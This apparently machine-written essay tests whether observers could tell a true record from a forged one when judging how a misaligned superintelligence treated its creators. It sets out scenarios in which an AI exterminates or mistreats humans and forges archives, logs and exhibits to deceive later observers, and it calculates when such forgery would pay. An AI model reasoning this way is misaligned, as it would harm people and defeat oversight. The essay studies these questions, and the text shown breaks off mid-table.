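# How a superintelligence's record of treating its creators could be verified or forged

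## The argument that a superintelligence would be judged by its record

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than humans at nearly every task. Researchers who worry about one often fear that its goals will conflict with those of the people who built it (the field calls such an AI misaligned), and that it will kill or dispossess them because it has other uses for their land, energy and atoms. A small literature, most of it published online since 2007, argues that even a misaligned superintelligence might hold back, because powerful strangers could one day learn how it treated the humans who made it and punish it or refuse to deal with it. This argument works only if strangers could learn what happened and the superintelligence could not deceive them about it.

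In one scenario, an AI takes control of Earth, and a million years later its probes meet those of another civilization. Before agreeing to a border or a trade, the other civilization asks what happened to the people who built the AI. The AI replies that they are well and shows archives, family photographs and a planet with people living on it. This may all be true, but the AI has had a million years alone with the evidence, and it might be able to show exactly the same things if it had killed everybody in the first week.

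### The five premises

Call the AI in this story the judged agent, the people who built it its creators, and anyone who later tries to find out what it did a later observer. The argument that the judged agent has reason to behave then needs five premises:

1. The judged agent thinks it may meet powerful observers.
2. Those observers care how it treated weaker agents.
3. They can learn what it did.
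4. They can tell a true record from a false one.
5. The penalty it expects for mistreating its creators outweighs what it would gain.

If all five hold, the judged agent should treat its creators decently whatever it ultimately wants, because punishment or exclusion would hinder almost any goal.

Premise 1 requires only that the superintelligence be unable to rule out aliens, not that any exist. Premise 2 is harder to defend, because it requires an alien observer to care how the superintelligence treated humans. *Message to Any Future AI* (Turchin, 2021) argues that an observer would care because conduct toward the weak reveals character, as when we judge a man by how he treats pets, children or employees. It compares the AI to the traveler in Parfit's hitchhiker, a puzzle in which a man stranded in the desert promises to pay a driver once they reach town, where he can refuse. Humans have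 likewise already given the AI its existence, and nobody can force it to return the favor. An observer looking for a trading partner would want to know whether it did. But an observer might not care, because it might regard humans much as humans regard honeybees, or might have disposed of its own creators long ago.

Premises 1, 2 and 5 remain largely guesswork because nobody has evidence about which minds exist out there or what they want. Premises 3 and 4, that observers could learn what happened and that they could spot a fake, depend on light, matter and the way evidence works, and physicists, archaeologists and cryptographers know a good deal about those. The discussion below tests these two premises, which can fail separately. The judged agent can defeat premise 3 by erasure (making a piece of evidence unreadable or impossible to find) and premise 4 by forgery (making evidence of something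 that did not happen).

### Observers and evidence

A later observer might be a biological civilization, an AI that such a civilization built, or a rival AI, and the rival need not come from far away. Chakrabarti's open letter to future AIs, *epistle to the successor* (2025), gives two examples. One is an AI that shares human values and has been hiding from the judged agent. The other is the judged agent's own distant sub-agents, whose goals may drift because it cannot supervise them faster than light. The evidence available to these observers would vary greatly. A rival on Earth may have watched the takeover, while an alien a thousand light-years away would have only the evidence that reached it or remained when it visited.

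Writers on the subject often add a simulator, a judge who runs the agent's whole world as a computer program. A simulator can read what happened directly from the machine, so a forgery made inside the simulation would not fool it, and the problem of verifying records hardly comes up.

Everyone else has only the record, meaning everything from which a later observer could learn about past conduct. Some of it is traces, the physical effects of past events, such as light that escaped from Earth, a layer of sediment, or a damaged surface. Some is testimony, which is any statement about the past, whether from a survivor or a server log. And some might be exhibits, living or simulated humans whom the judged agent shows as proof of good treatment. A piece of evidence may or may not have a custodian, somebody able to alter or withhold it. The judged agent is custodian of its own logs and, after a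 takeover, of most of the Earth's surface, but not of light that left Earth before the agent existed. Pieces of evidence are independent when they have different custodians, so that faking one does not fake the others. An observer will want as much independent evidence as it can get.

### Who has made the argument, and what they say about checking

The first judge proposed was a simulator. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, traces the idea to a message that Rolf Nelson posted to the SL4 discussion board in 2007. As Turchin recounts it, Nelson's plan was to promise publicly that if humans ever build a friendly AI, it will run copies of the rogue AIs that might have appeared instead, and will switch off any copy that destroys its simulated humanity. A real rogue AI could then never be sure that it was not one of the copies. The philosopher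 Nick Bostrom briefly discussed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* under the name "anthropic capture". The AI-safety researcher Nate Soares has since opposed all such schemes, arguing that clever simulation arguments will not trick a superintelligence into submission.

Another of Bostrom's papers brought aliens into the argument by suggesting that an AI be given the goal of following the lead of other AIs that might exist elsewhere. An early version of Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2017), which he entered for an AI alignment prize, already offered a deal that included aliens and simulators among the parties. His expanded 2021 text requires less of the aliens than Bostrom's proposal did, since they only have to be possible observers and don't have to lead anyone.

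Donald Hobson, commenting on a draft, objected that an AI that cares only about the real world will act as if it is real even when it suspects a simulation, because nothing it does inside a simulation could matter to it. Turchin replied that real aliens can take the simulator's place, since they may "eventually" find out that the AI betrayed its creators and trust it less in future deals. The argument then depends much more on premises 3 and 4, because aliens, unlike a simulator, have to work from evidence. The only mechanism Turchin offers at that point is that aliens may already be observing Earth. Elsewhere he remarks that benevolence put on for an observer stops as soon as the observer can no longer check it, so he prefers sincere benevolence. If an AI has no sincere benevolence, its treatment of its creators depends entirely on whether observers can check it.

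In 2023 James D. Miller, Olle Häggström, Roman Yampolskiy and Alexander F. Miller wrote a letter asking any future superintelligence to spare humanity, which Chakrabarti's text revises. The letter makes the most specific claim about checking in this early literature, that aliens might be able to tell whether the humans they meet are survivors or recent creations that replaced an exterminated population. They could know this either because they picked up signals that Earth has been leaking for decades or because they are watching now. Some advocates would add to those signals on purpose, with a broadcast. The idea is a good one because it gives the observer a piece of the record that the AI never held. But old transmissions would show only that humans existed and what they were like, not what the AI did after the transmissions stopped.

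Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, argues that there is probably a "cosmic host", an entity or group of entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale. It could include galactic civilizations, simulators, superintelligences, or perhaps gods. He thinks the host may uphold norms, and that humans have both prudential and moral reasons to build a superintelligence that respects them. He is advising the builders, not predicting that a misaligned AI would spare them. His account is still relevant to checking a superintelligence's record, because he describes the host as influencing regions it does not control by modeling how the actors there behave and making its own conduct depend on the model.

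A host of this sort predicts how an agent would behave, whereas other observers would inspect its record. A fake archive is useless against a host that has already worked out that the agent would fake one. But a host that has never met the agent needs some information to make its prediction, and if that information comes from the record, whoever controls the record can corrupt the prediction. Bostrom also suggests that the host might scrutinize how a civilization reached its choices as well as the choices themselves. A record detailed enough for that would be much harder to obtain than a record of who survived.

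Rewarding a superintelligence for its record raises the same problem as punishing it. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* puts the chance of literal human extinction, given a takeover, at around 25%, and one reason it gives for hope is that aliens might compensate an AI for keeping humans alive. The aliens would have to verify that the humans were alive.

The argument assumes that observers could verify how a superintelligence treated its creators. Adam Ford uses the phrase "cosmic auditability" for the confident view that history will be legible to those who come later. Other advocates of the argument concede that verification is one of its weaker points. The AI being judged might have made its humans look happy on camera. Worse, if checking is hard and faking is easy, it may do best to kill its creators and fabricate the evidence, and observers who foresee this may stop asking for evidence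 at all. Honesty would then earn nothing, and an AI that was kind for the sake of its reputation would lose its reason to be kind.

The best reply so far is that an AI that really has spared its creators will want this to be easy to check, so it will welcome inspectors and build durable records. It no doubt will, but a forger posing as such an AI will build durable records too. Only the inspectors, who might ask to look at the AI's mind as well as its planet, could tell the two apart. The reply concedes that a record has to be made easy to check. That looks like a better starting point than Ford's assumption that history as a whole is legible, because only particular traces held by particular custodians are.

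### When the threat deters

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)* treats an AI's conduct toward humans as a matter of the incentives it faces, in the way economists have long treated rulers and their subjects. The strong tend to serve the interests of the weak when, for example, jurisdictions compete with one another or the weak can trade on credit. Reputation among strangers would be one more incentive, and a simple condition describes when it fails. The judged agent mistreats its creators when

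G > pL + F

where G is what it gains by mistreating them, p is the chance that someone finds out and punishes it, L is what it loses in that case, and F is the cost of concealment. The last three terms hang together. An AI that spends more on concealment (a higher F) buys itself a lower p, and it will go on spending as long as the trade is worth making.

Turchin offers rough guesses at the numbers, which show how the condition works. If the AI assigns a 10% chance to meeting aliens and a 10% chance to being in a simulation, and in each case a 10% chance that sparing humans affects its survival, then each route contributes 1% and p is about 2%. In the 2021 *Message*, Turchin calculates the simulation route differently. He multiplies a 50% chance of being in a simulation by a 10% chance that the simulation is a test of behavior and a 10% chance that the test concerns violence toward creators,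 which gives 0.5%.

By comparison, he estimates that looking after humanity would take less than a millionth of the AI's resources, though for an AI that ran a whole galaxy, a millionth would still be the energy of 100,000 stars. Even his lower figure of 0.5% is 5,000 times a millionth. He values the atoms in human bodies at less than a ten-billionth of those resources. One can object that fractions make the argument look stronger than it is, because a more advanced AI could do more with the same matter and so gives up more in absolute terms, but the margin is wide enough to allow for a large correction.

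The judged agent could weaken this deterrent by forging its record. Losses here are measured as a share of the agent's whole future, so total ruin is L = 1, and d is the chance that aliens detect the forgery. Forgery reduces the alien part of p from 1% to d × 1%. If d is one in ten, p falls from 2% to 1.1%. If the forgery is perfect, p falls to 1%, all of it from simulators, whom forgery does not affect. An AI that accepts Hobson's objection will remove the simulators' part too, which leaves a total deterrent of d × 1%, or zero if the forgery is perfect.

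How good a forgery must be depends partly on what the AI would lose if it were caught. If mistreating humanity gains the AI a millionth of its future, and aliens who detected the forgery would ruin it completely, then d, the chance that the forgery fails, must be below one in ten thousand. Making the forgery must also use up less than the millionth gained. Under these assumptions mistreatment looks unattractive, and a fairly modest ability to detect fakes would be enough to protect humanity. But the assumption of complete ruin favors the argument. If the aliens only drove a harder bargain, the AI might lose a thousandth of its future, and a forgery that fails just under one time in ten would be good enough.

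G may also be far larger than a millionth. Turchin says that for a young AI, still improving itself and not yet secure, being switched off by humans would be a billion times worse than going without their atoms. He advises it to make itself indestructible and leave the humans alone, which is sensible advice if the AI has time to follow it. If it doesn't, and free humans carry a 1% risk of ending it, then removing them gains it 1% of its future, as much as the whole alien part of the penalty. For an AI in that position that disregards simulators, a forgery with even odds of success would be worth making if it used less than half a percent of everything the AI would ever have.

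## What it takes to verify a record

How often a forgery succeeds depends on the observer as well as the forger. An observer who knows that the agent being judged has reason to lie will not take a favorable record at face value. A record is clean if nothing in it suggests a crime. A clean record is evidence that the agent treated its creators well only if such a record is more likely when it did than when it mistreated them and covered this up.

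### The likelihood ratio

Forensic scientists put a number on this comparison. The likelihood ratio, as Fenton and Neil define it in *Calculating the Likelihood Ratio for Multiple Pieces of Evidence* (2021), is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Write E for a clean record, K for "the agent was kind to its creators" and M for "the agent mistreated them and tried to hide it". Then

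LR = P(E | K) / P(E | M)

where the bar means "given that". A ratio above 1 favors kindness, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 means that the observer has learned nothing.

Strictly, the alternative to K also includes agents that mistreated their creators and did not hide it. Such agents would seldom leave a clean record, so counting them would make a clean record look more reassuring than it does here. Leaving them out is safer, because a superintelligence that expected to be judged would presumably have hidden its mistreatment.

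Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the evidence should move the observer's belief. In its odds form,

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × LR

Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, describes a patient whose odds of being sick are 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90% of sick people and 30% of healthy ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 3, which raises the odds to 3:4. That is a probability of about 43%, so the patient is still more likely to be healthy than sick.

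Suppose the observer starts at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, and a kind agent leaves a clean record 95% of the time. (The other 5% allows for accidents and lost archives.) If an unkind agent can fake a clean record 90% of the time, the ratio is 0.95/0.90, and a clean record raises the observer's belief in kindness to only about 51%. If an unkind agent can fake one only 10% of the time, the ratio is 9.5 and belief rises to about 90%. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a more suspicious observer, who starts at 1%.

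| Evidence found | Likelihood ratio | Belief, from 50% | Belief, from 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One piece, fakeable 90% of the time | 1.06 | 51% | 1% |
| One piece, fakeable 10% of the time | 9.5 | 90% | 9% |
| Two such pieces that stand or fall together | 9.5 | 90% | 9% |
| Two such pieces, independent | 90 | 99% | 48% |
| Three such pieces, independent | 857 | 99.9% | 90% |

A second piece of evidence may add nothing if the same custodian holds both. If the judged agent holds both the hospital files and the census, and can fake the census whenever it can fake the files, then an observer who has seen the files learns nothing from the census. Less extreme cases are not much better. If an agent that has faked the first piece has an 80% chance of faking the second, two clean pieces raise belief from 50% to about 92%, compared with 99% for independent pieces.

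Separate custodians are not quite enough either, because the observer may not know how good the forger is. Suppose it thinks the agent is equally likely to be a poor forger, who succeeds with any given piece 10% of the time, or a superb one, who succeeds 90% of the time. One clean piece raises its belief from 50% to 66%. A second piece, from a different custodian, raises it only to 69%, because a superb forger would probably have got to both. Scientists often avoid this problem by designing experiments in which they know the relevant probabilities beforehand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* says that any dispute about what the results mean then comes down to what people believed at the start. Nobody can run that experiment on a superintelligence's forgeries, so the observer has to estimate the agent's skill and should not rely on the agent's own estimate.

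The same comparison determines whether the threat of punishment deters. Suppose observers punish every agent that cannot show a clean record. They will punish 5% of kind agents by mistake, and if forgeries work 90% of the time, they will punish 10% of unkind ones. Mistreating the creators therefore raises the risk of punishment by only five percentage points. If the penalty is total ruin and there is a 1% chance that aliens who would punish the agent matter at all, the expected loss is still 0.05% of the agent's future. That is 500 times the millionth of its future it might save by getting rid of humanity. So a record too weak to convince anybody could still deter an agent that has little to gain. It would not deter a young and insecure AI that stood to gain 1%. If forgeries worked 95% of the time, it would deter nobody, because observers would punish kind and unkind agents equally often.

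### Four claims about the creators

An observer who wants to verify that an agent treated its creators well might want to establish, from easiest to hardest, that the creators existed, that they survived, that they lived well by their own standards, and that the agent treated them well for a particular reason.

The creators' existence is the easiest thing to verify, because almost any artifact of theirs will do. But an artifact doesn't prove that they survived. Museums have dodo skeletons, for example, even though dodos are extinct.

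Survival proves little about welfare. Chickens outnumber every other bird on Earth, but their numbers don't show that they live well. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* describes a future in which humans survive at bare subsistence, without political power and with their technology restricted, while the superintelligence expands through the cosmos without them. A head count would not reveal any of this. An alien that measured calories and lifespans might conclude that well-fed prisoners were living well. To judge welfare, the observer has to know what humans want, which is why the claim includes the words "by their own lights".

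Even if the observer establishes that the humans live well, it still doesn't know why the agent looks after them. A trainer may give a racehorse excellent care and sell it for meat when it stops winning. An agent that cares about humans and an agent that wants to impress strangers will treat humans alike for as long as strangers might be looking, so their behavior has a likelihood ratio close to 1 between the two motives. Motive is even harder to infer when the care takes few of the agent's resources. *Why ASI might preserve its progenitors* compares an agent that looks after humans using almost none of its resources to a philanthropist who gives away a tiny fraction of a fortune to gain a good reputation. Much greater generosity would be a better signal of trustworthiness, though the essay adds that an untrustworthy agent could also send it.

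How far up this list an observer must go depends on its purpose. If it only wants to punish agents that exterminated their creators, it can stop after checking whether the creators survived. An observer choosing a trading partner also needs to know the agent's motive, to predict how the agent will treat others when no one is observing it.

### Authentic, unaltered, complete and true

Much of the evidence for the harder claims would be testimony, such as logs, archives and letters. The modern standard for record-keeping, Standards Australia's *AS ISO 15489.1* (2017), lists four marks of an authoritative record: authenticity, reliability, integrity and useability. The International Council on Archives' *Principles and Functional Requirements for Records in Electronic Office Environments* (2008) has a similar list that includes completeness, but neither list includes truth.

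Four of these properties matter here. A record is authentic if it is what it claims to be. It has integrity if nobody has altered it since it was made. It is complete if it leaves out nothing relevant, and true if things happened as it describes them. Archivists sometimes divide these properties differently (Ohio State University Libraries' *Trustworthy Electronic Records*, for example, counts completeness as part of integrity), but an observer needs to check each one separately. Suppose the judged agent runs a hospital and presents its log. The log does come from the hospital, nobody has altered an entry, and every patient it lists as cured was cured. But the hospital turned away everybody it expected to die. The log is authentic, unaltered and true, but it omits those people, so anyone who used it to estimate human health would be badly wrong.

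A record can also be authentic but false. *Diplomatics* (Duranti, 1989) explains how the discipline of that name, the study of the origin, form and transmission of documents, distinguishes three kinds of authenticity. A document is legally authentic if a public authority has vouched for it, diplomatically authentic if it follows the practice of its supposed time and place and carries the right signature, and historically authentic if its contents are true. Each can occur without the others. If an official issues a certificate in perfect form but with a wrong fact in it, the certificate is legally and diplomatically authentic and historically false. A forged record can also be true. Medieval landowners who lost their charters to fire or war sometimes wrote new ones with the same contents and put counterfeit seals on them.

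Duranti argues in *Reliability and Authenticity* that proving a record authentic never makes it more reliable than it was when it was made. An electronic seal or time stamp on a carelessly made message shows that the message hasn't changed since, but its contents remain as doubtful as before. A record's reliability depends on how it was made. Users need to know that somebody competent made it under controlled conditions soon after the event, and that this person had a duty or a direct interest to get it right. The superintelligence being judged is competent and prompt, but if it has something to hide, it has an interest in making the record inaccurate.

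One old remedy is to involve a second party when the record is made. In Roman towns, officials copied private agreements into public registers, and Duranti notes that the copy could be more reliable than the original because a public procedure produced it. For the same reason, a log that a rival AI helped to keep at the time would be better evidence than any number of logs that the agent being judged wrote alone and sealed afterward.

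Ancient lawyers also trusted the archive itself, holding that a document became authentic by being kept in the right place, such as a temple, a treasury or a public office. People took advantage of this by depositing forgeries in records offices, and the emperor Justinian's code eventually had to set rules for detecting them. A superintelligence that owned every archive on Earth could do the same far more easily, because it wouldn't need an official to accept its forgeries. In the nineteenth century, scholars found a better method. They collected documents that a single office had issued to many different recipients and compared them, using each recipient's copy as independent evidence about the others.

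Courts also separate authenticity from truth. A jury may see a genuine letter and conclude that its writer was lying. Under the US federal *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence*, a party needs only enough evidence to support a finding that an item is what the party claims it is. A draft note in the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), by the committee's chair, Judge Jesse Furman, describes this threshold as significantly lower than the one for reliability.

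### Doubting one forger and doubting everything

Once an observer starts to suspect that archives are forged, it is not obvious where the suspicion should stop. The philosopher Bertrand Russell pointed out that the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with people who "remember" a past that never happened. This is logically possible because every memory and document we have exists now, and could exist now whatever came before. Russell thought the idea tenable but uninteresting, and used it to show what memory consists of, not to defend it.

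*On remembering an unreal past* (1966) disputes even the logic. It argues that there cannot be both apparent memories and records of the same events if those events never happened. If this is right, memories and records together guarantee that the events took place. But the guarantee would be of little use against a forger who can implant memories and plant documents. Either the forger has produced both for events that never happened, which would refute the argument, or its documents do not count as records, and the observer still has to find out which documents do.

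Total scepticism also makes investigation pointless. Under Russell's hypothesis, every piece of evidence is exactly as probable as it would be if the past were real, so every likelihood ratio is 1, no matter who holds the evidence. The hypothesis also gives no reason to suspect the judged agent in particular, since evidence that the agent had a motive would be as worthless as the rest.

Suspicion of a particular forger is a different sort of doubt, and an observer can test it. The judged agent has a motive and limited resources, and it was built at a certain time. How much it could forge depends on how hard it is to fabricate physical traces. It could have rewritten the hospital files, but not altered light that left Earth before it was built. If the agent is a forger, the evidence in its custody should make it look better than the evidence outside its custody, and the observer can compare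 the two.

Judges have had to draw the same distinction since convincing fake video became easy to make. A court may believe a fake, or a party may dismiss genuine evidence by pointing out that fakes exist, which lawyers call the liar's dividend. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidance, which Lee (2026) summarizes in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, is that the existence of deepfake technology is not enough to support a claim of fakery. In one of the Ontario cases it cites, *R. v. Medow*, the court accepted that deepfakes are real and improving but rejected an unsupported claim that police had manipulated body-camera footage.

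Furman's committee has drafted a two-step US rule for alleged deepfakes. Whoever alleges that an item is a deepfake must first produce evidence from which a reasonable person could find that it is fake. If they do, the party offering the item must show that it is more likely than not authentic. The committee has held the draft back, partly because only fifteen judges in a survey said they had dealt with the problem. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported in November 2026 that officials were close to shelving the wider project on AI evidence.

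Requiring the doubter to go first makes sense when fakes are rare. A later observer cannot assume they are rare when the evidence comes from a superintelligence that has had a planet to itself for a million years. The observer would do better to start at the draft rule's second step and make the superintelligence show that its record is probably genuine.

Verification can also fail by rejecting genuine records. In 1675 the Jesuit scholar Daniel van Papenbroeck published careful principles for testing old parchments, applied them to a charter of the Frankish king Dagobert I, and wrongly declared it a forgery. His mistake threw doubt on all the charters of Dagobert's dynasty, most of which were held by a single monastery, and the Benedictine Jean Mabillon answered him only six years later. If an examiner made the same mistake with an honest superintelligence's archives, the superintelligence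 would gain nothing from its honesty.

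## How the speed of light limits later observers

The judged agent cannot control light that has already left Earth, because nothing travels fast enough to overtake it. An observer who is far enough away and looking at the right time will therefore receive some evidence the agent has never altered.

### Light cones

Physicists draw these limits on a graph with distance in light-years on the horizontal axis and time in years on the vertical axis, so a ray of light rises at 45 degrees. If a dot marks the takeover of Earth, one ray rises from it to the left and another to the right. The region between them is the takeover's future light cone, which contains every place and time at which anybody could feel the takeover's effects or learn that it happened. If a second dot marks an observer, two rays reach it from below. The region between those rays is the observer's past light cone, which contains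 everything the observer could know about.

An observer d light-years away sees Earth as it was d years ago. Someone 1,000 light-years away who looks today sees the Earth of the eleventh century. Someone in the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light-years away, sees it as it was long before *Homo sapiens* existed.

Later observers may be unable to see an event even if it lies within their past light cone. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, points out that our long-distance observations come mainly from the edge of our past light cone. We have lost the light that reached us earlier, and very few particles travel at between 1% and 99% of the speed of light, which could have carried the same information more slowly. The light of a takeover would form a thin shell around Earth, growing in radius by a light-year every year. Observers would have a chance to see the event only if they were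 looking toward Earth when the shell passed, so a species that evolved later would have missed it permanently.

A later observer on Earth could ask a distant witness about the takeover. A witness at distance D sees the takeover D/c years after it happens, and its report takes another D/c years to reach Earth, so the observer can have the report 2D/c years after the takeover. A million years after the takeover, reports could have arrived from anywhere within 500,000 light-years, which includes the whole Milky Way but not Andromeda. These reports would come from someone other than the superintelligence being judged, unless it had reached the witness first.

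### Warning time

An agent traveling at speed v needs d/v years to cover a distance that light covers in d/c. If it sets out at the moment of the takeover, the observer has

warning time = d/v − d/c

between seeing the takeover and meeting the agent, and longer if the agent leaves later. A commenter on *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create*, an essay that proposes broadcasting such a warning, worked out the case of Andromeda. A ship traveling at 90% of the speed of light takes about 2.78 million years to get there, which gives the inhabitants some 280,000 years. The same formula gives the other figures here.

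| Speed of the agent | Warning at 1,000 light-years | Warning in Andromeda |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5c | 1,000 years | 2.5 million years |
| 0.9c | 110 years | 280,000 years |
| 0.99c | 10 years | 25,000 years |
| 0.999c | 1 year | 2,500 years |

The agent cannot reach a distant observer before the evidence does, but a very fast agent arrives soon after it. By the time observers see a civilization expanding at half the speed of light, it has already covered half the distance to them, and Ord notes that the time between detection and arrival shrinks toward zero as the expansion speed approaches that of light. A witness that immediately transmits copies of what it saw puts them beyond the agent's reach, because the copies also travel at the speed of light. If it keeps only a single copy at home, it may lose that copy when the agent arrives.

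Signals are harder to guard against. If the agent starts transmitting an hour after the takeover, its version of events arrives an hour after the light from the takeover. *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* is mostly about transmissions containing malicious code, but a plausible false account of the takeover would travel at the same speed.

The agent also has to wait to find out who was watching. It could not hear back from Andromeda for five million years, and it would have to decide what to do with its creators long before then. This delay strengthens the reputation argument, because the agent cannot assume it would escape the consequences of mistreating them.

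### Light that comes back

When a star explodes, some of the light heading in other directions strikes clouds of dust and scatters toward Earth, arriving years or centuries after the direct light. Astronomers call this a light echo. Krause, Tanaka and colleagues (2008), in *Tycho Brahe's 1572 supernova as a standard type Ia explosion*, used one to examine a supernova that the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had watched more than four centuries earlier. They found a glowing patch about three degrees from the remains of the star and saw it shift by 1.4 arcseconds in 22 days, as expected for a light echo. They collected its light for four hours with the 8.2-meter Subaru telescope in Hawaii. The spectrum matched those of ordinary type Ia supernovae, which are explosions of white dwarf stars, and settled a long dispute about what kind of explosion Tycho had seen.

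An observer who missed an event may be able to see it later through its light echo, but only if the event was extraordinarily bright. At its peak, Tycho's supernova shone about three billion times as brightly as the Sun. Earth reflects roughly a ten-billionth of the Sun's light, so the supernova was about thirty billion billion times as bright as Earth, and astronomers still needed a large telescope to see its echo.

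Dust also blurs events in time. Light scattered from the far side of a cloud has traveled further than light from the near side, so the echo mixes light from different dates. Krause and colleagues therefore had to compare their spectrum with those of other supernovae averaged over the first 90 days after the explosion. *On the nature of Tycho Brahe's supernova* (2022) explains that the brightest days dominate such a mixture. A massacre on a planet would not produce bright days, and the steady light of the planet's star would far outshine any light it did add. Each dust grain also scatters light from the whole planet at once, so no picture of the surface survives.

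A black hole can also bend light around itself and send it back the way it came. In *Retro-MACHOs*, Holz and Wheeler calculated that sunlight returned this way might reveal a stellar-mass black hole at the edge of the solar system. The giant black hole at the center of the Milky Way is about 26,000 light-years away, so in principle it returns sunlight that left some 52,000 years ago. In *The black hole at the galactic center as a possible retro-lens*, De Paolis, Geralico and colleagues estimated this image of the Sun at about magnitude 47, a million times too faint for a telescope that can reach magnitude 32. Dust would dim it in visible light to about magnitude 100. The image of Earth would be ten billion times fainter than the Sun's.

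### When expanding civilizations would meet

How long a judged agent would wait for its first observer depends on how common expanding civilizations are, which nobody knows. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known estimate, based on a model of "grabby aliens". In this model, every grabby civilization expands at the same constant speed, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilization displaces it. It can arise only in a region that no other has taken.

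The model has three parameters, and each has a rough estimate from something we can observe:

- The number of hard steps n, meaning evolutionary steps so unlikely that most planets never complete them in the time available. The chance of completing them all by time t grows as t to the power n. The history of life on Earth suggests a power between 3 and 12, with 6 as a middle value.
- The rate at which grabby civilizations appear. The model treats the present date as a typical date for one to arise, on the assumption that humans have some chance of starting one soon.
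- The speed of expansion. Slow civilizations would by now look enormous in our sky, and we see none. If they expand quickly, most of the places from which anyone could see them are places they have already taken. Hanson and colleagues infer a speed of more than half that of light.

Under these assumptions, grabby civilizations already control 40–50% of the universe, and our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. With n at 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, the middle half of the simulated waits falls between about 490 million and 2.2 billion years, and only 1% are shorter than 19 million years. The million-year wait in this report's opening scenario would be unusually short.

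The timescale is only as reliable as its assumptions. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, argue that there may have been no hard steps. Humans may have appeared when they did because Earth's surface took billions of years to become habitable for complex life. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, does not assume hard steps and asks how rare self-spreading technology must be for the universe not to be full of it already. If it spreads at a tenth of the speed of light, one origin per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by today. That makes large-scale expansion look easy, but the model does not predict when two expanding civilizations would meet.

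We may also be able to infer less from the empty sky than Hanson's team assumed. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machines might expand without doing anything conspicuous, so such an expansion could already be on its way. Ord describes how a civilization might do this on purpose, by delaying visible activity in each galaxy until its light could no longer escape the region the civilization is going to settle. The judged agent could hide its later expansion this way, but it would be too late to hide the takeover if that had been visible.

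Suppose that the agent and another civilization start expanding toward each other at the same moment, each at half the speed of light, and meet after 600 million years. If we ignore the expansion of space, light from the takeover reaches the other civilization's nearest outposts after 400 million years. Those outposts then have 200 million years before the meeting to watch the first 300 million years of Earth's history under the agent. In general, if both expand at speed s and meet after time T, the warning time between the light's arrival and the meeting is T(c − s)/(c + s), where c is the speed of light. At three-quarters of the speed of light, the warning time falls to a seventh of T. The outposts would have to be watching the right galaxy when the light arrived and be able to make out something useful from 400 million light-years away.

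Because space is expanding, some observers are too far away ever to see the takeover. According to Ord, light that leaves Earth now will never reach a galaxy that is currently more than 16.5 billion light-years away. An observer more than half that distance away might see the takeover but could never get a response back to Earth. In about 150 billion years, the Milky Way and its immediate neighbors will be cut off from everyone else. These figures assume that dark energy, which accelerates the expansion, stays constant. If Hanson's team is roughly right, though, the nearest rivals started well within these limits, so the expansion rules out only judges the agent was unlikely to meet anyway.

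### Punishment after a long delay

On Earth, reputation works partly because the next deal comes soon. A shopkeeper who cheats today loses customers next week. A superintelligence might wait hundreds of millions of years for its first trading partner, a delay Ford calls the "long first turn". It could exploit its creators and their planet, grow as fast as possible, and start behaving better shortly before contact.

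The research group Forethought argues in *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) that a similar problem makes long-distance justice unworkable. When a galaxy is conquered, the news may take millions of years to spread. Punishing the aggressor would take a lot of resources, and the inhabitants of every other galaxy would rather strengthen their own defenses and leave the punishment to someone else. If defense is easier than attack in space, they may be unable to punish the aggressor at all.

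Light delay also makes trade hard to enforce. In one of the essay's examples, Earl on Earth agrees to run hedonium (matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible) while Andy in Andromeda runs copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl finds out two million years later, having kept his side of the bargain the whole time. Forethought would instead put an incorruptible AI guard on every probe that leaves the solar system to prevent violations. That might work among colonies with a common origin, but nobody can install a guard on an alien civilization's superintelligence after it has taken over.

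The argument is strong against expeditions to punish a distant wrongdoer, but weaker against a stranger who meets the agent anyway and refuses to deal with it, since the stranger loses only the deal by refusing. Ford's own reply to the long first turn is that a lasting stigma and demands for restitution could still deter. An agent that reformed before contact would still carry the stigma if observers had found out about its earlier conduct. In the 600-million-year example, the light of that conduct arrives 200 million years before the agent does.

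Whether a penalty so far off matters to the agent depends on how much it discounts the future. If it discounts by even one part in a million per year, a loss 200 million years away carries practically no weight today. If it does not discount at all, the delay hardly reduces the penalty. The smallest stars will burn for trillions of years, so the agent would still have nearly all of its future to lose if contact came after two billion years.

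Restitution would also have to take more from the agent than it gained, including whatever it built with those gains. That amount would be small if the gain was only a millionth of the agent's resources, but a young AI whose position is insecure would rather face a demand for restitution in 200 million years than be switched off next week.

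## What could be seen of Earth from other stars

An observer whose telescopes point the right way when the light of a takeover arrives still has to get information from that light. As a starting point, Sheikh, Huston and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Earth Detecting Earth* how far away our own instruments could detect us. They considered only transmitters and detectors of the kind humanity had in 2024 or was already developing. They counted a technosignature (a sign of technology that can be detected from a distance) as detectable if its signal was at least five times as strong as the noise. For signs that used to be stronger, such as some air pollution, they used the peak level. One astronomical unit (AU) is Earth's distance from the Sun, and a light-year is about 63,000 AU.

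| Sign | Farthest detection | Detector and observing time |
|---|---|---|
| Planetary radar | 12,000 light-years | 197 radio dishes, 1 hour |
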